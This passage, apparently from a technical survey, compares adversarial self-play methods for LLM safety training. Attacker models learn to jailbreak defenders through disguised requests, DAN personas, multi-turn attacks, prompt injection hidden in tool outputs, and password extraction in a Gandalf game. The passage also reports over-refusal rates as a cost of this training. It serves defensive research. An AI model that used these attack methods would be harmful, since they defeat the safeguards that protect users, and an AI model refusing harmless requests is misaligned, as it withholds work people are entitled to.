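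A more drastic remedy is to retrain the defender from its original weights in every round. LifelongSA, which Haoyu Wang and colleagues published in 2025, does this in both of its rounds. Resistance can't fade gradually from one round to the next, but the defender has to learn all of it again each time.

If the defender were forgetting, cross-play results would show an early attacker doing better against a later defender than against an earlier one. *AgentSafeEvo* reports that every attacker does worse against later defenders, even though the defender trains only against the current attacker. The lessons in that run seem to have been compatible enough for the defender to keep them without training against a pool of past attackers.

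### The cost in refusals

To discourage over-refusal, Liu and colleagues train on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless requests. The attacker rewrites half of each group, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. The unchanged requests work like permanent replay because they don't depend on how the attacker develops.

Liu and colleagues also mix in ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, with answers written by the original model. On Qwen2.5 14B, this raised the defender's win rate in AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 21% to 38%. It also made attacks from the WildJailbreak dataset succeed 37% of the time instead of 27%.

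Over-refusal tests can give different results because they measure different mistakes. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer, while WildJailbreak includes harmless requests structured like jailbreaks. *MAGIC* reports that a defender trained on plain harmful requests, without an attacker, answered 99.6% of the harmless XSTest questions but only 49.6% of the jailbreak-like ones. AdvGame's Llama defender improved from 84% to 88% on XSTest, but the share of harmless jailbreak-like requests it answered fell from 99% to 70%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to a weak attacker that wrote too few convincing harmless decoys, and suggest adding more of them to the training data.

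LifelongSA is an extreme case. In tests, it let through only 0.1% of harmful WildJailbreak attacks but answered just 11% of the harmless requests that resembled them.

### Joint training without a pool

The following four systems train the attacker and defender against each other without storing past opponents.

| System | Models | Updates | Attacker's main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues | One for both roles | Both roles together | Opposite of the defender's |
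| AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues | Two | Both together | Separate, based on the type of request |
| *MAGIC* | Two | In turns | Opposite of the defender's |
| *AgentSafeEvo* | Two | Both together | Opposite of the defender's average over several attempts |

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, and an instruction sets its role. As attacker, it reasons privately and rewrites a request. As defender, it sees only the rewritten request, reasons privately and replies. Each training step updates the same weights on both roles. Liu and colleagues standardise the rewards separately for each role, which they found critical for one model to learn from opposite signals.

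They compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of prompts. The next table gives their results for Qwen2.5 14B. DAN is a collection of prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona without restrictions.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless jailbreak-like requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
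| Defender only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary fine-tuning | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play gives clearly better protection against WildJailbreak attacks, but the training requests come from the same dataset. Self-play's advantage on DAN disappears once both methods include ordinary fine-tuning. With the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models, self-play is also better on WildJailbreak but slightly worse on DAN and on HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks.

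The comparison also changes two things at once. The defender-only version apparently trained on the original requests, while the self-play defender also saw disguised versions written by an attacker that was itself being trained. The self-play defender's advantage could come from seeing disguised requests, even if the attacker had never improved.

Liu and colleagues also trained only the attacker, against a defender that never changed. They had GPT-4o assign about 250 attacks from each method to one of 35 known tactics, and calculated an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where

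$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

and $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. This number equals the actual count if all tactics are equally common, and it approaches 1 if a single tactic dominates. Self-play reached 4.6 and attacker-only training 1.9. The attacker facing a fixed defender wrapped its request in a detailed story 86% of the time, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. A defender that learns therefore seems to push the attacker towards other tactics, though three of the 35 still made up 82% of the self-play attacks. With harmless requests alone, the difference was smaller, at 4.9 against 3.3.

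The paper gives a second measure of novelty, based on how unlikely the attacks are under the original model. The main text reports scores of 24.7 for self-play and 8.6 for attacker-only training, but the appendix attributes the 8.6 to the original model's own attacks. The measure is therefore evidence that training changed what the attacker wrote, but not that self-play was more inventive than attacker-only training.

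### Attacks outside the training game

Three teams attacked Qwen2.5 7B before and after Self-RedTeam training using PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt after reading the target's replies. The attack success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% in the tests by Liu and colleagues, from 45.0% to 37.2% in those by Paulus and colleagues, and from 44.4% to 31.9% in *MAGIC*. The model's improvement carries over to an attack that was not part of training, but the size of the improvement depends on the set-up.

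Multi-turn conversations remain a serious weakness. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges. Liu and colleagues tested it with X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. They used 50 harmful goals, with ten plans for each goal and three turns per conversation.

| Model | Attack success before training | After Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% | 62% |
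| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 66% |

The test used 50 goals, so the improvement amounts to four goals on the 7B model and five on the 14B model. *MAGIC* reports a similar test on the 7B model that also counted individual attempts, of which 50.7% succeeded before Self-RedTeam training and 50.4% after it. The share was somewhat lower for MAGIC's own defender, at 43.0%, but at least one of ten attempts still succeeded for 85% of the goals.

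### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Freezing the attacker gives a cleaner test than removing it, because the defender still faces newly written attacks, but from an attacker that doesn't improve. Three of the four systems include this comparison.

| System and test | No defender training | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
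| AdvGame, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| MAGIC, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| AgentSafeEvo, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| AgentSafeEvo, MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% |

Most of the protection comes from training against an attacker of any kind. In the four rows where the learning attacker gave a better result, the frozen one had already achieved between 69% and 99% of the total reduction. (AdvGame's frozen attacker had learned only to write in the right format.)

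In MAGIC, updating the attacker during training made the defender more useful but not harder to attack. Attacks succeeded less often against the defender trained with a frozen attacker, but that defender also refused more often. It answered 81% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 94.5% for the defender trained with a learning attacker, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 23% instead of 33%.

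*AgentSafeEvo*, from October 2026, makes the strongest case for a learning attacker. Its defender is an agent that uses tools over several turns. The attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs, and can hide an attack in any of them. Both models start from Qwen3 8B. The attacker first learns to imitate about 10,000 attack tasks and 10,000 harmless ones, because without this step it can't reliably write a coherent task. The defender gains or loses one point for safety and one for completing the legitimate part of the task.

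The attacker's reward alone doesn't select the tasks that teach the defender most. If an attack makes every attempt fail in the same way, the attacker gets a high reward, but all the defender's rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to learn from. An attack that works half the time earns the attacker less and teaches the defender more. *AgentSafeEvo* therefore multiplies both models' updates by

$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\max_k|s_k-\bar s|},$$

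where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task $i$, $\bar s$ is the average of these deviations over tasks from the same starting point, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Tasks with mixed results count for more.

With these weights, attack success on Agent-SafetyBench fell further, from 22.9% to 17.8%, and accuracy on ALFWorld, a test of planning in a simulated household, rose from 37% to 44%. Applying the weights only to the attacker's updates gave the lowest attack success, 14.1%, but ALFWorld accuracy dropped to 29%, slightly below the untrained model's. So the weighting affects the balance between safety and usefulness as well as the speed of learning.

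In cross-play on 100 unseen starting points, the initial attacker succeeded against the original agent 56% of the time and the final attacker 93%. The final attacker still succeeded 50% of the time against the final defender. That defender let through only 6% of AgentDojo's attacks, which don't adapt to the defender. Training also raised the attacker's success rate against models it had never trained with, from 44% to 81% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 12% to 22.5% on GPT-5.

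### One model or two

Liu and colleagues share weights between the attacker and defender so that the model discovers its own blind spots instead of adapting to the habits of an outside attacker. Sharing also avoids a second model, which would double the memory needed or complicate the training. Self-play needed no extra GPU memory but took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone.

*MAGIC* objects that the two roles pull the same weights in opposite directions. In the earlier formula, the gradients for attacking and defending would have a negative dot product, so progress in one role would undo progress in the other. This can happen but isn't inevitable, because the roles have different instructions and a network can learn to behave differently under each. Self-RedTeam's attacker became more varied while its defender became safer, so any conflict did not stop either from learning.

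There is better evidence that habits carry over between the roles. When Llama 3.1 8B played both roles, 25% of the attacker's outputs were refusals to write an attack, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's general tendency to refuse. Paulus and colleagues and *MAGIC* found that Llama also refuses when the attacker is a separate model, which supports that explanation.

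Attacker refusals are easier to fix when the attacker and defender are separate models. Paulus and colleagues used a version of Llama without safety training as the attacker and the ordinary version as the defender. When the two roles share weights, both have to start from the same version. When Liu and colleagues started from the one without safety training, attacker refusals fell to 7%, but the final defender answered only 81% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 94% when they started from the ordinary version.

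Paulus and colleagues also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe to use as a defender. This is a strong objection to releasing a shared model, because a user could give it the attacker's instruction. The training game wouldn't reveal the problem, since it tests the model's safety only when it plays the defender. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend extra instructions, classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and controlled access. If the attacker and defender are separate models, the developer can keep the attacker private.

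### Should the rewards be exact opposites?

The second dispute is over whether the payoff should be zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues argue that exactly opposite rewards make the attacker's job too easy. The defender scores badly for gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection, so an attacker with the opposite reward could win by confusing the defender into writing it.

AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the defender mistake one type of request for the other, so that it complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A nonsensical response to either type brings the attacker little reward. A separate check rejects prompts that no longer match the original request.

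The objection depends on how the judge treats nonsense. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC check only whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. If the judge labels nonsense as harmless and not a refusal, the defender gets the full reward for it on a harmless request, and the attacker gains nothing. AgentSafeEvo is more exposed, because its attacker benefits when the defender fails at legitimate work and could try to write impossible tasks. AgentSafeEvo's weighting should discourage this somewhat, since a task on which every attempt fails in the same way has no variation in reward and so gets a low weight.

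The experiments don't settle either dispute. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO and individual scores. Paulus and colleagues tested both on Qwen2.5 7B, along with the main version of AdvGame.

| Defender | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless jailbreak-like requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100% |
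| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 93.6% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |

Between the second and third rows, the number of models and the reward both change, so the table can't show which matters. The training budgets also differ. AdvGame runs could use 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or 768 GPU-hours, while Self-RedTeam typically needed four GPUs of the same type for two to four hours. On HarmBench and DAN, the larger improvement comes between the last two rows, where both versions already have separate models and rewards that aren't opposites. The learning method and the judge therefore seem to matter at least as much as the number of models and the reward.

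*MAGIC* is a useful test because it separates the attacker and defender models but keeps opposite rewards for safety and refusal. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against its 7B defender and 44.2% against Self-RedTeam. The scoring may favour MAGIC because Qwen3Guard judged both its training and this test, while Self-RedTeam normally trains with WildGuard. The difference was smaller when GPT-4o judged attacks that adapted to each defender. PAIR succeeded 25% of the time against MAGIC and 32% against Self-RedTeam, and TAP, which searches a tree of possible prompts, succeeded 36% and 40% of the time. MAGIC's attacker was also trained on thousands of examples in 20 rewriting styles before the game began. These results show that separate models can work well with opposite rewards, but not that separating them caused the improvement.

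### What averaged weights can replace

AdvGame keeps no old opponents, but it does keep a running average of each model's weights:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\gamma\,\bar\theta_t+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{t+1},\qquad \gamma=0.95.$$

The averaged attacker writes the prompts for training and the averaged defender writes the replies. They are also the models that the developer keeps at the end. (The formula in the paper gives the new weights the factor 0.95, but the text calls 0.95 a decay rate, which normally applies to the old average. The literal version would be almost the same as no averaging, so the large effect of removing the average favours the reading used here.)

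An averaged copy of each model can steady training as a pool does. Neither side has to respond to every small change in the other's latest version, and only one extra copy of each model is needed. Without averaging, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on AdvGame's DPO defender rose from 4.7% to 19.9%, and that of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. With GRPO, however, averaging raised the two rates from 14.9% to 33.6% and from 22.3% to 55.6%. Paulus and colleagues explain that DPO can learn from text that a slightly different model wrote, whereas GRPO seems to need the current model's own output.

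In runs of up to 1,000 steps with $\gamma=0.95$, about half of the average comes from the last 14 steps and less than 1% from anything more than 100 steps old. If the attacker abandons a tactic for 300 steps, the averaged attacker has almost certainly abandoned it too. The tactic then no longer appears in training, so any remaining resistance has to come from what the defender retains from earlier steps. Training against a stored attacker could reintroduce the tactic.

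Averaging the weights of several models also produces a single strategy, which may not behave like a mixture of those models. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn will multiply it by 4 whether the weights are (2, 2) or (−2, −2). Averaging the two sets gives (0, 0), so the network outputs zero for every input. Successive checkpoints are usually similar enough for averaging to work, but two defenders that resist different attacks may not be.

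Finally, a developer can't build a payoff matrix from an average. Once the old models have been merged into one, the developer can't test them separately, give more weight to an attacker that has become dangerous again, or check whether a new defender has lost a defense that an earlier one had learned. Storing a few checkpoints alongside the average would make all three possible.

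## Pools of strategies written by language models

A language model can serve as the oracle without further training. The developer puts the opponent's pool, or a summary of it, into a prompt and asks for a strategy that beats it. The model writes a program or a piece of text, which joins the pool. Because no weights change, adding a new strategy can't damage an old one. Short programs also run quickly, which makes a full payoff matrix practical to compute.

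Safety researchers have seldom used pools of strategies written by language models. *ACEA* (2026), a paper on testing attackers and defenders against each other, notes that the closest systems, including Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, adapt both sides by updating weights. Most of the evidence on written strategies therefore comes from other games, such as rock-paper-scissors and contests between computer programs.

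### One round of Code-Space Response Oracles

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reinforcement learning in PSRO with calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The games are symmetric, so both players share one pool of Python programs. The pool starts with one simple program, and each of the 20 rounds has four steps.

1. Every program in the pool plays every other. The results fill the payoff matrix, and a solver finds the equilibrium mixture $\sigma$ of the restricted game.
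2. The system assembles a prompt from the rules of the game, a specification of the function that the model must write, and the programs that make up $\sigma$. It can include their source code or a description in words, which another call to the model produces. The prompt ends with an instruction to write a best response.
3. The model writes a program, which plays against opponents drawn from $\sigma$ and earns an average payoff $u$.
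4. The system may ask for improvements, and then adds the program to the pool.

Hennes and colleagues tried three versions of the last step. The zero-shot version accepts the first program. Linear refinement gives a losing program and its score back to the model to rewrite, up to ten times, and keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher. The third version uses AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which many parallel threads prompt a language model to modify earlier programs, favouring those that score well.

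Linear refinement stops as soon as $u$ reaches zero, so it can accept a program that only breaks even. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a true best response earns more than zero unless $\sigma$ is already an equilibrium of the full game. In rock-paper-scissors, a program can break even on average against any opponent just by choosing its moves at random.

As the pool grows, the opponents' code may no longer fit in the prompt. The system can then include only the five opponents with the most weight in $\sigma$, or only those above a minimum weight. These filters change the prompt, but the new program's score still depends on the whole of $\sigma$.

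### Rock-paper-scissors against 43 old programs

A match in the main experiment lasted 1,000 throws. Playing at random is an equilibrium strategy, but it wins nothing from a predictable opponent. Hennes and colleagues tested each final mixture against 43 programs from international competitions, ranging from one that always plays rock to the competition winners. The table gives the average throws won minus throws lost, the worst result against any one program, and the difference between them.

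| Method | Average return | Worst loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, opponents described in words | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Linear refinement, code of the top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Linear refinement, opponents described in words | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| Zero-shot, opponents described in words | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Zero-shot, nothing about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
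| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B predicting every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Contextual regret minimisation, an older learning method | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

Programs written by language models did far better than PSRO with neural networks, but the older learning method beat them on both measures. The programs also scored slightly below Gemma, which had no training for the game and just continued the sequence of moves. However, Gemma needs 1,000 calls for each match, while linear refinement needs at most 220 to write all its programs, plus any calls for descriptions. The best single program combined 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and would have placed between second and third in the original competition.

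AlphaEvolve, the strongest of the three oracles, had the smallest worst loss but also the lowest average return of the written strategies in the table. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs lose their weight in the equilibrium, so the oracle gains little from learning to exploit them. Many of the 43 test programs are weak, so strategies that can exploit weak programs earn a higher average return.

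Without opponent information, Gemini's general knowledge of the game was enough for an average return of 135, about the same as with descriptions. But one of the old programs beat the resulting mixture by 614 throws, so the pool mainly helped by removing severe weaknesses.

### Code or words, and how many opponents

The next table gives the difference score for every combination of refinement, format and filter, apart from AlphaEvolve. (The ± figures appear to be standard errors, because the best runs are too far from the averages for them to be standard deviations.)

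| Refinement and format | No filter | Top five opponents | Minimum weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, words | 63.5 ± 11.4 | 55.8 ± 40.0 | 46.9 ± 48.9 |
| Zero-shot, code | −54.3 ± 118.7 | 30.9 ± 51.0 | 7.4 ± 45.0 |
| Linear refinement, words | 67.7 ± 21.4 | −44.3 ± 105.7 | −26.4 ± 54.2 |
| Linear refinement, code | 84.5 ± 26.1 | 122.1 ± 9.8 | −125.8 ± 101.6 |

Without refinement or a filter, descriptions beat code by 118 points, which is about one standard error. Hennes and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty processing a large body of source code in one pass, and that a summary makes the task manageable. With refinement, code does better under two of the three filters, perhaps because exact details become useful once the model can test and correct its answer. Five runs per setting are too few to establish either pattern.

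Showing the model the top five opponents usually worked better than showing it only those above a minimum weight. According to Hennes and colleagues, the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program, so a minimum weight may leave only one opponent in the prompt. The model then writes a narrow counter to that opponent, which fails against the rest. Round 4 of the four-by-four example has the same problem.

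The table moderately supports this explanation. If it is right, both alternatives should beat the minimum-weight filter, and they do in six of the eight comparisons. The largest gap, 248 points for refined code, is also the least likely to be due to chance. To test the explanation directly, one could record how many opponents each prompt contained and check whether the brittle programs came from prompts with only one opponent.

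The worst loss to 43 known programs is only a lower bound on exploitability. The same paper's poker experiment used a weaker test, with three opponents, and the worst losses always came against a near-equilibrium player. AlphaEvolve's mixture lost 4.4 points to that player, compared with 9.8 for linear refinement, 19.6 for zero-shot prompting and 58.4 for PSRO with reinforcement learning. These figures measure how much a strategy loses to sound play, not how much it could lose to an opponent that exploits it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy but loses every round to one who always chooses paper.

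### Earlier versions of the written oracle

*Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a PSRO oracle for Checkers. The system estimates each entry of the payoff matrix from 1,000 games and finds the equilibrium by fictitious play. It then writes a "mixture bot", a program that picks one of the pooled programs at random before each game, using the equilibrium probabilities. The language model receives the mixture bot's full code in its prompt and writes several candidate programs. The candidate with the highest win rate against the mixture bot joins the pool.

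Bachrach and colleagues did 20 runs of five rounds each with CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023. Each run started with three programs written without an opponent in mind. After five rounds, these three made up 3/8 of the pool but had only about a quarter of the equilibrium weight, so the newer programs were better on average. It is unclear whether describing the opponent in the prompt caused the improvement, because each new program was the best of several candidates, and that selection would probably have produced better programs even if the prompt had said nothing about the opponent. They also didn't test the pool against outside programs.

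In a third variant, the strategies are single moves stated in words. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 70B to play several small games. One was Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their troops among battlefields and the side with more troops on a battlefield wins it. Without help, the model favoured 13 allocations, 12 of which were easy to beat, typically because they left at least one battlefield empty.

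Kempinski and colleagues then tried the three opponent rules compared earlier for fine-tuned models. The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies.

| Game | Latest opponent only | All past opponents equally | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis coach, a game of ordering four players | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

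As theory predicts, responding only to the latest opponent produced cycles, which lasted three rounds in Colonel Blotto and four in the tennis game. Equal weighting did slightly better than the equilibrium mixture in Colonel Blotto and much better in the tennis game, but far worse in the auction. The equilibrium mixture took 22 rounds to settle in Colonel Blotto, compared with 5 for equal weighting.

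The prompt design may explain some of this slowness. In the equilibrium version, each prompt describes one opponent strategy drawn from the mixture, and the most common reply joins the pool. In the four-by-four example, even a perfect model would never propose d3 if each prompt showed only a1 or only a2. Showing the whole mixture, as Bachrach and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

Dropping old strategies also seems to have done harm. Late in the Colonel Blotto run, Kempinski and colleagues started replacing strategies in the equilibrium version's pool instead of only adding them, because the amount of computation was growing. Exploitability had been falling but then rose quickly.

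### Solvers against problem generators

Algorithm Space Response Oracles (ASRO) is closer to the contest between attackers and defenders because its two sides have different jobs. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, set programs that solve practical problems against programs that generate hard ones. The problems were packing items into bins as they arrive, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and planning delivery routes. For solver $s$ and generator $g$, the payoff is the average relative gap between the solver's cost and a reference value:

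$$U(s,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\left[\frac{V(s,x)-v^*(x)}{v^*(x)}\right].$$

Here $V(s,x)$ is the cost of the solver's answer to problem $x$, and $v^*(x)$ is the best known cost or an estimate of it. The solver minimises $U$ and the generator maximises it. In each of eight rounds, ASRO solves the restricted game and adds a new program to each pool.

Unlike in Code-Space Response Oracles, the oracle's prompts contain no opponents. The model receives earlier programs from its own side, with a request for a new idea, a combination, a refinement, different constants or a simpler version. Opponents affect only the scoring, where each candidate's result is a weighted average over the opposing mixture, so the limit on prompt length doesn't restrict how many opponents count. The drawback is a larger search. With five kinds of request, one call to the bin-packing solver's oracle produces about 400 candidate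 programs.

Between 30% and 40% of the training problems always come from a fixed, ordinary generator. Like the unchanged requests in Self-RedTeam, these problems keep the solvers from specialising in strange cases.

In one bin-packing run, the equilibrium put most of the generators' weight on a program whose items looked easy to pack at first but left awkward gaps later. The next solver gave up some immediate fit to keep its remaining space usable. The table compares ASRO's solvers with solvers found by the same kind of search on a fixed distribution of problems. Both searches used DeepSeek-V3.2.

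| Test problems | Gap with fixed training problems | Gap with ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, the fixed training distribution | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Bin packing, hard set with items in ascending order | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| City tours, random cities | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| City tours, more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Delivery routes, large and varied set | 25.71% | 13.65% |

Ke and colleagues also tested whether the pools were necessary. On the tour problem, they trained one version on a richer fixed mixture of problems and another by pitting only the latest solver against the latest generator. Both improved on the original fixed training, but neither matched ASRO, especially on larger problems. Some of the gain in the table therefore comes from varied or adversarial problems, and the pools add to it. ASRO also did better when both methods had the same running time.

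An inaccurate reference value can distort the game, as a biased judge can. In bin packing, ASRO uses a lower bound on the number of bins when it can't prove the optimum. If the bound is below the optimum for some kind of problem, even a perfect solver uses more bins than the bound, and the generator receives a payoff for finding a loose bound. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect reference values add noise to the comparison of generators.

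### Training against every past champion

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pool but doesn't solve a restricted game. It uses Core War, a 1984 game in which small assembly-like programs, called warriors, compete to crash each other in a simulated computer's shared memory. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly modifies warriors to find one that does well against all the previous champions. The best one becomes the next champion, and earlier champions stay unchanged.

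This resembles giving every past opponent equal weight, but the champions all fight in the same memory at once. The surviving warriors share a fixed amount of reward at every moment, so a new warrior can gain when its opponents destroy one another. A table of one-on-one results wouldn't record this effect.

The first experiment ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. A warrior that the model wrote without search defeated 1.7% of them on average, while warriors chosen as the best of eight attempts together defeated 22.1%. After 1,000 search steps against each target, the evolved warriors together defeated 89.1% of the human ones and defeated or tied with 96.3%. But an average evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9%.

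The collective figure is a poor measure of the pool's strength. If the warriors' successes were independent, ten warriors with a 27.9% success rate each would include at least one that succeeds against 96% of the opponents. Such a collection of specialists would help a player who could see the opponent before choosing a warrior, but anyone who had to choose in advance would still lose most fights.

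The second experiment ran several rounds from each of 96 starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. On average, later champions defeated or tied with a larger share of these, and one warrior from the runs defeated or tied with 84.5%. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in their results against the human-written warriors, although their source code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits. The trend is weak and appears only when many runs are combined. On the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

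Within a run, champions also changed less between later rounds. This is partly because the newest champion is one of two opponents in round 2 but only one of ten in round 10, so the objective changes less each time. Such a slowdown would occur even if many strong strategies remained undiscovered. The growing similarity between separate runs is better evidence of a common solution, because a slower-moving objective doesn't by itself make separate runs more similar.

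Kumar and colleagues varied how many past champions each new warrior faced. Increasing the number from one to ten reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions by 77%. Average generality rose in the runs at every history length, including one, so progress didn't require a long history of opponents. But even the runs with one opponent started each search from all the earlier champions, so they still benefited from an archive.

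### A password game for language models

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) applied strategies written by language models to red-teaming. In its version of Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, GPT-4o mini holds a secret password and the attacker tries to obtain it. An attacker is a short program containing a prompt and a function that works out the password from the reply. A defender consists of instructions to the model and optional checks on the incoming prompt and the outgoing reply. A program judges the result by testing for an exact match, which avoids the mistakes of a language-model judge.

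The game has seven defenders, one for each level. Level 1 offers no protection, and level 2 tells the model to keep the secret. Level 3 checks the reply with a text filter, and level 4 checks it with a language model. Levels 5 and 6 apply the same two checks to the incoming prompt, and level 7 combines all four checks.

Dharna and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 300 attackers in each run. The simplest method keeps one attacker and tries to improve it. Novelty search keeps every attacker that differs from those in its archive, however weak it is. The quality-diversity method also replaces a stored attacker with a similar one that performs better. The no-feedback control shows the model a previous attacker but no results. The table gives the median success rate over four runs.

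| Method | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 100% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Novelty search | 100% | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| One attacker at a time | 100% | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| No feedback | 100% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Feedback made the largest difference. The archive mattered less, since the method that kept only one attacker came close to the best result on most levels. Each success rate comes from ten games per attacker, so small differences between the first three rows mean little.

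Dharna and colleagues then had the model write defenders, starting from levels 3 to 6. Each new defender had to answer harmless questions correctly before it could enter the pool. Within ten iterations, every method, including the control without feedback, produced defenders that stopped all 18 of the strong attackers selected from the first experiment. Dharna and colleagues conclude that defence is easier than attack in this game, and that an automated loop would probably close weaknesses as soon as it found them.

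Two features of the experiment limit that conclusion. The 18 attackers didn't adapt to the new defenders, so the experiment didn't test whether another round of attack would get through. The task was also easy by design. The model was given four checks to start from, and Level 7 had already stopped every attacker by combining them. A program that knows the password can also search a reply for it directly, whereas a defender against harmful advice has no single string to look for.

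### What prior knowledge leaves out of reach

When the model's weights are fixed, the loop can change only the prompt and which outputs to keep. A strategy that the model writes with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ attempts to find on average. With 400 candidates, as in ASRO's bin-packing search, the chance of finding it is 33% if $p$ is one in a thousand and 0.04% if $p$ is one in a million.

Kempinski and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their loop reaches an equilibrium in a finite game if the model can produce every strategy, because the pool eventually contains them all. They add that nucleus sampling, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, may break this condition. The model can then never produce a strategy that requires one of the discarded tokens. If the loop is also set to stop when the model produces nothing new, it can end while a better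 reply exists.

Feedback can make an unlikely strategy reachable by dividing the search into steps. Suppose a strategy needs two ideas, each with a 1% chance of appearing in an attempt. Getting both at once takes 10,000 attempts on average. If the first idea improves the score on its own, the loop can keep it and then search for the second, so finding both takes about 200 attempts.

Level 7 of the password game seems to lack such a step. Attacks that got past the checks on replies asked plainly for a disguised answer, while those that got past the checks on prompts disguised the request but received a plain answer. An attack must disguise both the request and the answer to beat level 7, and disguising only one scores zero. Dharna and colleagues add that the prompt must happen to contain the right specialists, and that the model must combine them without breaking either. They expect more capable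 models to succeed. The failure of a 2024 model is weak evidence about what models can do in late 2026.

Dharna and colleagues also infer from the control's failure on levels 5 to 7 that the solutions were probably outside the model's training data. But the same model beat levels 5 and 6 once it received results, with no change to its weights, so it already had the knowledge to write those attacks. The control shows only that the model was unlikely to write them without guidance. In their other game, a chase between a fast car and a more agile target, the control produced pursuers about as good as those from the other methods. They suggest that the model had already learned from textbooks and public code how to write such controllers.

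Core War is a stronger test of how models handle unfamiliar code, because its assembly language is rare in training data. Without search, the model's warriors defeated 1.7% of the human-written warriors. With search, they collectively defeated 89.1%. Within each round, the archive keeps the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of running processes. When Kumar and colleagues kept only a single best warrior instead, the search did worse, especially in later rounds. Many useful intermediate programs fight poorly, so a search that keeps only the current best discards them.

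When a model is asked to attack other language models, its safety training may also stop it from writing strategies it could otherwise produce. The password game mostly avoids this problem because the secret is a harmless word. When the goal was harmful, the reasoning model described earlier from *Learning to Attack and Defend* often censored its own attacks until further training changed its weights. Showing such a model more of the opponent's pool might improve its strategies, but it wouldn't stop the model from censoring them.

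## Which guarantees carry over

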